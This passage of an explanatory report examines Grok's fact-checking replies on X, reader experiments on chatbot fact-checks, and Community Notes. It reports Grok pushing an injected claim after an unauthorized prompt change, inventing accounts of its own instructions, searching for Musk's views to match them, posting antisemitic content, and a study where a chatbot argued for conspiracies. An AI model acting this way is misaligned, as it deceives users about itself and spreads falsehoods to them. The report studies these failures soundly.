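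xAI did not name the person or disclose exactly what had changed, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok offered its own version, in which the prompt told it to accept the genocide claim as real even when the question was unrelated. When the AI expert David Caswell asked who was responsible, it named Elon Musk as the most likely culprit, according to Chopra and colleagues. Neither answer is good evidence, because a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions as easily as it invents the location of a video.

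The episode still differs clearly from the errors about footage. Grok brought up one topic whatever the question was, and the replies started suddenly and lasted a few hours. The errors about footage went on for more than a year, involved many different events and often resembled those of other companies' chatbots. The unauthorised instruction on 14 May also can't have caused the errors about the India–Pakistan conflict that can be dated to 7 and 8 May.

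Other cases are harder to classify. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI openly instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then published antisemitic posts, and Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) concluded that both the instructions and the material Grok collects had likely played a role.

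A company can also influence answers without telling the model what to say. In July 2025, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and tried to align itself with them. Willison documented that xAI then added a line to the prompt calling for independent analysis. No verdict on war footage is known to have relied on such a search, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the published prompts have been incomplete before and xAI does not publish the searches used for each reply.

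## Effects on readers and on Community Notes

The harm from a wrong verdict depends partly on whether people believe it. Researchers have tested this in surveys and on custom-built chat pages, but there is no evidence from X. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren, who studied Grok's live replies, measured whether users accepted them.

### Do people believe chatbots' fact-checks?

The experiment closest to conditions on X is a preregistered survey in which Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks by language models to 1,592 people in the United States. Participants' beliefs moved towards the verdicts by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. For comparison, Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 participants in which professional fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

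When participants knew which chatbot had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. This is the more realistic condition, because X always shows the bot's name.

The split over Grok could come from what it writes or from its name. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested the effect of political slant without a famous name by building two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-leaning views, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In the first study, 412 US adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second study, another 293 people picked one chatbot and used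 it for all eight headlines.

Every answer had to start with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Trust changed by these average amounts:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

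Political distance between the participant and the chatbot made little difference. It mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the other side, where trust rose less if the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant. Participants still preferred a chatbot from their own side. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

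These results don't necessarily conflict with the partisan split over Grok. Participants knew the two test chatbots only by a list of example news outlets, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Grok or of Elon Musk. Those opinions may affect how they take Grok's answers, though neither experiment isolated that effect.

The changes in the table may somewhat overstate the conversation's effect. He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after the conversation, but had no group that simply rated the headlines twice. Participants who had just consulted a fact-checking tool may have felt expected to change their answers. They also gave the second rating straight after the chat, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

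Readers do not seem to discount a fact-check because AI helped to produce it. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people, labelling fact-checks as either human-written or AI-assisted. Those labelled AI-assisted still improved people's ability to tell true from false.

### The early result with ChatGPT

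An older experiment had a much less encouraging result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks by human professionals or by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that could not search the web. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

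The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. When participants had to view ChatGPT's fact-checks, it fell by 4.5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

ChatGPT's errors explain much of the gap. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. The human fact-checks had hardly changed belief in false headlines. They had worked mainly by persuading people to believe true ones, which ChatGPT usually failed to confirm.

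The chatbots He and colleagues tested were far more accurate, giving the correct verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true. They could search current news and had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible. He and colleagues point out that their participants could also ask follow-up questions, whereas DeVerna and colleagues showed participants fixed text. The earlier result is still a good example of how an inaccurate chatbot affects people, but it doesn't reliably indicate how they respond to current chatbots in general.

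The two experiments also found different effects from uncertain answers. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure, while He and colleagues found that answers opening with "Unverifiable" lowered trust in them. The difference may be due to wording. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it, which a reader could take as mild support. "Unverifiable" is harder to read that way. On X, many of Grok's wrong answers about war footage were hedged more like ChatGPT's, giving a false location as "likely".

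### When the verdict is wrong

A chatbot that can persuade people of its correct verdicts can usually persuade them of its mistakes too. Both headline experiments, in which the chatbots made real errors, support this. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT called four true headlines false, belief in those headlines was 12.75 points lower among people who saw its fact-checks than among people who saw none. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so this is good evidence that the fact-checks caused the difference, but only for four headlines. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of that error.

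In He and colleagues' experiments, chatbots did more damage by calling true headlines false than by calling false headlines true. Calling a true headline false lowered trust by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. Calling a false headline true raised trust by less than half a point, and in the second study this change was only just statistically significant. The difference would fit an analysis of 67 earlier articles, cited by Wack and Warren, in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

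These numbers give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. If a correct verdict moves trust by *c* points in the right direction and an incorrect one by *w* points in the wrong direction, the average effect is helpful when the share of correct verdicts is above

w / (c + w)

With the figures from the first study, the threshold is 0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96), or about 51%, for true headlines and 0.45 / (0.78 + 0.45), or about 37%, for false ones. The calculation leaves out "Unverifiable" answers and assumes that errors on easy and difficult claims are equally convincing.

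A chatbot that passes these thresholds can still mislead many people. Take the fake airport video from June 2025, for which 34% of Grok's replies were false confirmations before a Community Note appeared. If all the other replies had clearly rejected the video, and readers had responded as they did to headlines, average trust would have fallen by

0.66 × 0.78 − 0.34 × 0.45 ≈ 0.36

points. That is less than half the 0.78 points that consistent denials would have achieved, and about a third of the people asking would have come away trusting the fake more than before.

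The chatbots in these experiments made their errors unprompted. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues instead instructed a chatbot to mislead. Participants in three preregistered studies named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The chatbot was as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. This setting is further from X because the chatbot had a long conversation in which to persuade. Still, the random assignment makes the result strong evidence that a model can change people's minds even when it argues for something false.

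None of these experiments used war footage with a false caption. Readers might be harder to persuade about a video they can see for themselves, or easier to persuade if they assume the chatbot has examined the video and found its source.

### Fewer notes after Grok arrived

Reply bots could also affect readers indirectly by reducing the number of corrections people write. Someone who gets a quick answer from Grok may see no need to request or write a Community Note.

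In a working paper that Indicator describes, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou studied how Grok's launch on X in March 2025 affected Community Notes. They extended the trend from the three months before the launch to estimate what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, notes written and ratings all declined by statistically significant amounts.

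A study like this estimates Grok's effect as the difference between the actual number and the number on the extended trendline. Suppose 40,000 people wrote notes in December, 41,000 in January and 42,000 in February. Extending that line gives 43,000, 44,000 and 45,000 for the next three months. If the number stays at 42,000, the estimated loss grows from 1,000 to 3,000 contributors, even though the number hasn't fallen. Statistical significance shows that the gap is larger than ordinary fluctuation around the line, but not that the line was the right forecast.

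The earlier trend may not have continued. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the number of people writing at least one note a month rose quickly in 2023 and had levelled off at around 40,000 by the second half of 2024. The trend was also estimated from only three months, which included Donald Trump's return to the White House and Meta's announcement that it would replace professional fact-checkers with its own notes system. Either event could have temporarily raised interest in Community Notes.

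Contributors may also have been losing interest for reasons unrelated to Grok. Indicator reports that X never displays roughly 90% of notes, and its writer, who co-authored a preprint on the programme, sees signs of fatigue among contributors. A few departures matter because a small group does much of the work. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

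The fall in requests is the easiest part of the result to attribute to Grok, since requesting a note and tagging a bot serve much the same purpose. But fewer requests would not necessarily lead to fewer notes. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes typically appeared before a post had received five requests, the study's threshold, so contributors were mostly finding posts on their own. If Grok also caused the fall in notes and ratings, it must have changed how contributors behaved.

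Renault and colleagues saw the same drop in proposed notes after the launch. They suspect chatbots replace notes more than complement them, but say their paper offers no evidence of a causal effect. A stronger study would compare languages or topics where users quickly adopted Grok with those where they rarely used it. If Grok caused the drop, proposed notes should have fallen more where users adopted it quickly.

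Replacing Community Notes with Grok replies would matter because few people see a typical Grok reply, while a displayed note reaches everyone who sees the post. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) cites research showing that posts get fewer likes and reposts once they carry a note.

### Posts with more Grok tags

Bobek and colleagues appear to contradict Zhou and Hou. They tested whether posts where users tagged Grok more often were more or less likely to receive a displayed note. Their model controlled for the post's topic, its likes, replies and reposts, the size of the author's following and other differences. The number of tags had no significant association with displayed notes or with note requests. Each standard deviation increase in tags was associated with a change of less than 1% in the estimated odds of a displayed note.

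Zhou and Hou asked whether activity across the whole programme fell after Grok arrived, while Bobek and colleagues asked which posts received notes once Grok was there. If Grok's arrival had made every contributor write a fifth fewer notes, whatever the post, the chance of a note might have fallen from 5% to 4% both for posts with one tag and for posts with fifty. Zhou and Hou's method would detect that fall, but a comparison between posts would show no difference. Bobek and colleagues' model also deliberately removes month-to-month changes, and their sample has no untagged posts for comparison.

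Their count of tags is also rough, because they collected only about 2,000 exchanges a day, a small fraction of Grok's output. A post with dozens of tags could easily appear in the sample with one or two. Random error of this kind tends to hide a real association, so the result is only weak evidence that none exists.

Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok and Community Notes operate largely in parallel, but they cannot determine whether one influences the other. Newer data on timing are consistent with Grok users and note contributors simply noticing the same posts. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that had a note of any kind, contributors wrote the first note before anyone asked Grok about the post in 45.5% of cases. In the median case, the first note came half an hour after the first question.

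### AI-written notes and the Boston protest video

The two systems have become less distinct since September 2025, when X began accepting notes written by AI programs. Outside developers build the programs, and human raters still decide which notes X displays. In November 2025, CJR found that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at about 18% in January 2026 and later reported that eight bots were writing half of all Community Notes.

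Some of these notes may depend on Grok, since developers can build their note writers on Grok or other models, according to Quartz. Li and Bakker's note-writing system used a Grok model to search for evidence. Grok's reply bot also cites Community Notes, as it did with the airport video. A mistake can therefore pass from an AI-written note to the reply bot. A program that later searches X may then find the bot's reply and use it as support for another note.

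A mistaken note in October 2025 shows how the first part of this loop can happen. MSNBC had posted a video of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests against President Trump. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note dating the video to 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that it was from that month's protest.

The note was a draft that some users could see and rate, and X never displayed it under the video, but people shared screenshots of it. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post that he later deleted, and others publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually acknowledged its error and posted a screenshot of the incorrect note. Sofia Rubinson, a senior editor at NewsGuard, told CJR that she could not remember an earlier case in which a screenshot of a note had spread a false claim before raters had finished rating the note.

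In the terms used for reply bots, this was a false denial. The rating system worked as designed and kept the note off the post, but it could not stop the screenshots from circulating. Once they were on X, any chatbot that searched for the video could find posts saying it was old. The case shows how an error can enter the loop, but CJR does not report that Grok repeated the claim.

The loop also makes agreement between the two systems less informative. Suppose a note writer and a reply bot are each wrong about 20% of posts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 4% of posts, and a reader has good reason to trust a verdict they agree on. If the bot copies the note, both will be wrong about 20% of posts, but the reader will see what look like two separate checks.

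Human raters are the main safeguard, and they catch errors. CJR found a draft that dated an incident to September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another that called him a private citizen. Raters kept both from being displayed. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Indicator that people value AI notes, citing the growing number on display. But well over three-quarters of the notes written between September and November, by humans and AI programs alike, still had no final rating when CJR examined them. AI programs can keep adding drafts to that backlog, and Zhou and Hou's results suggest that the number of human ratings may have been falling.
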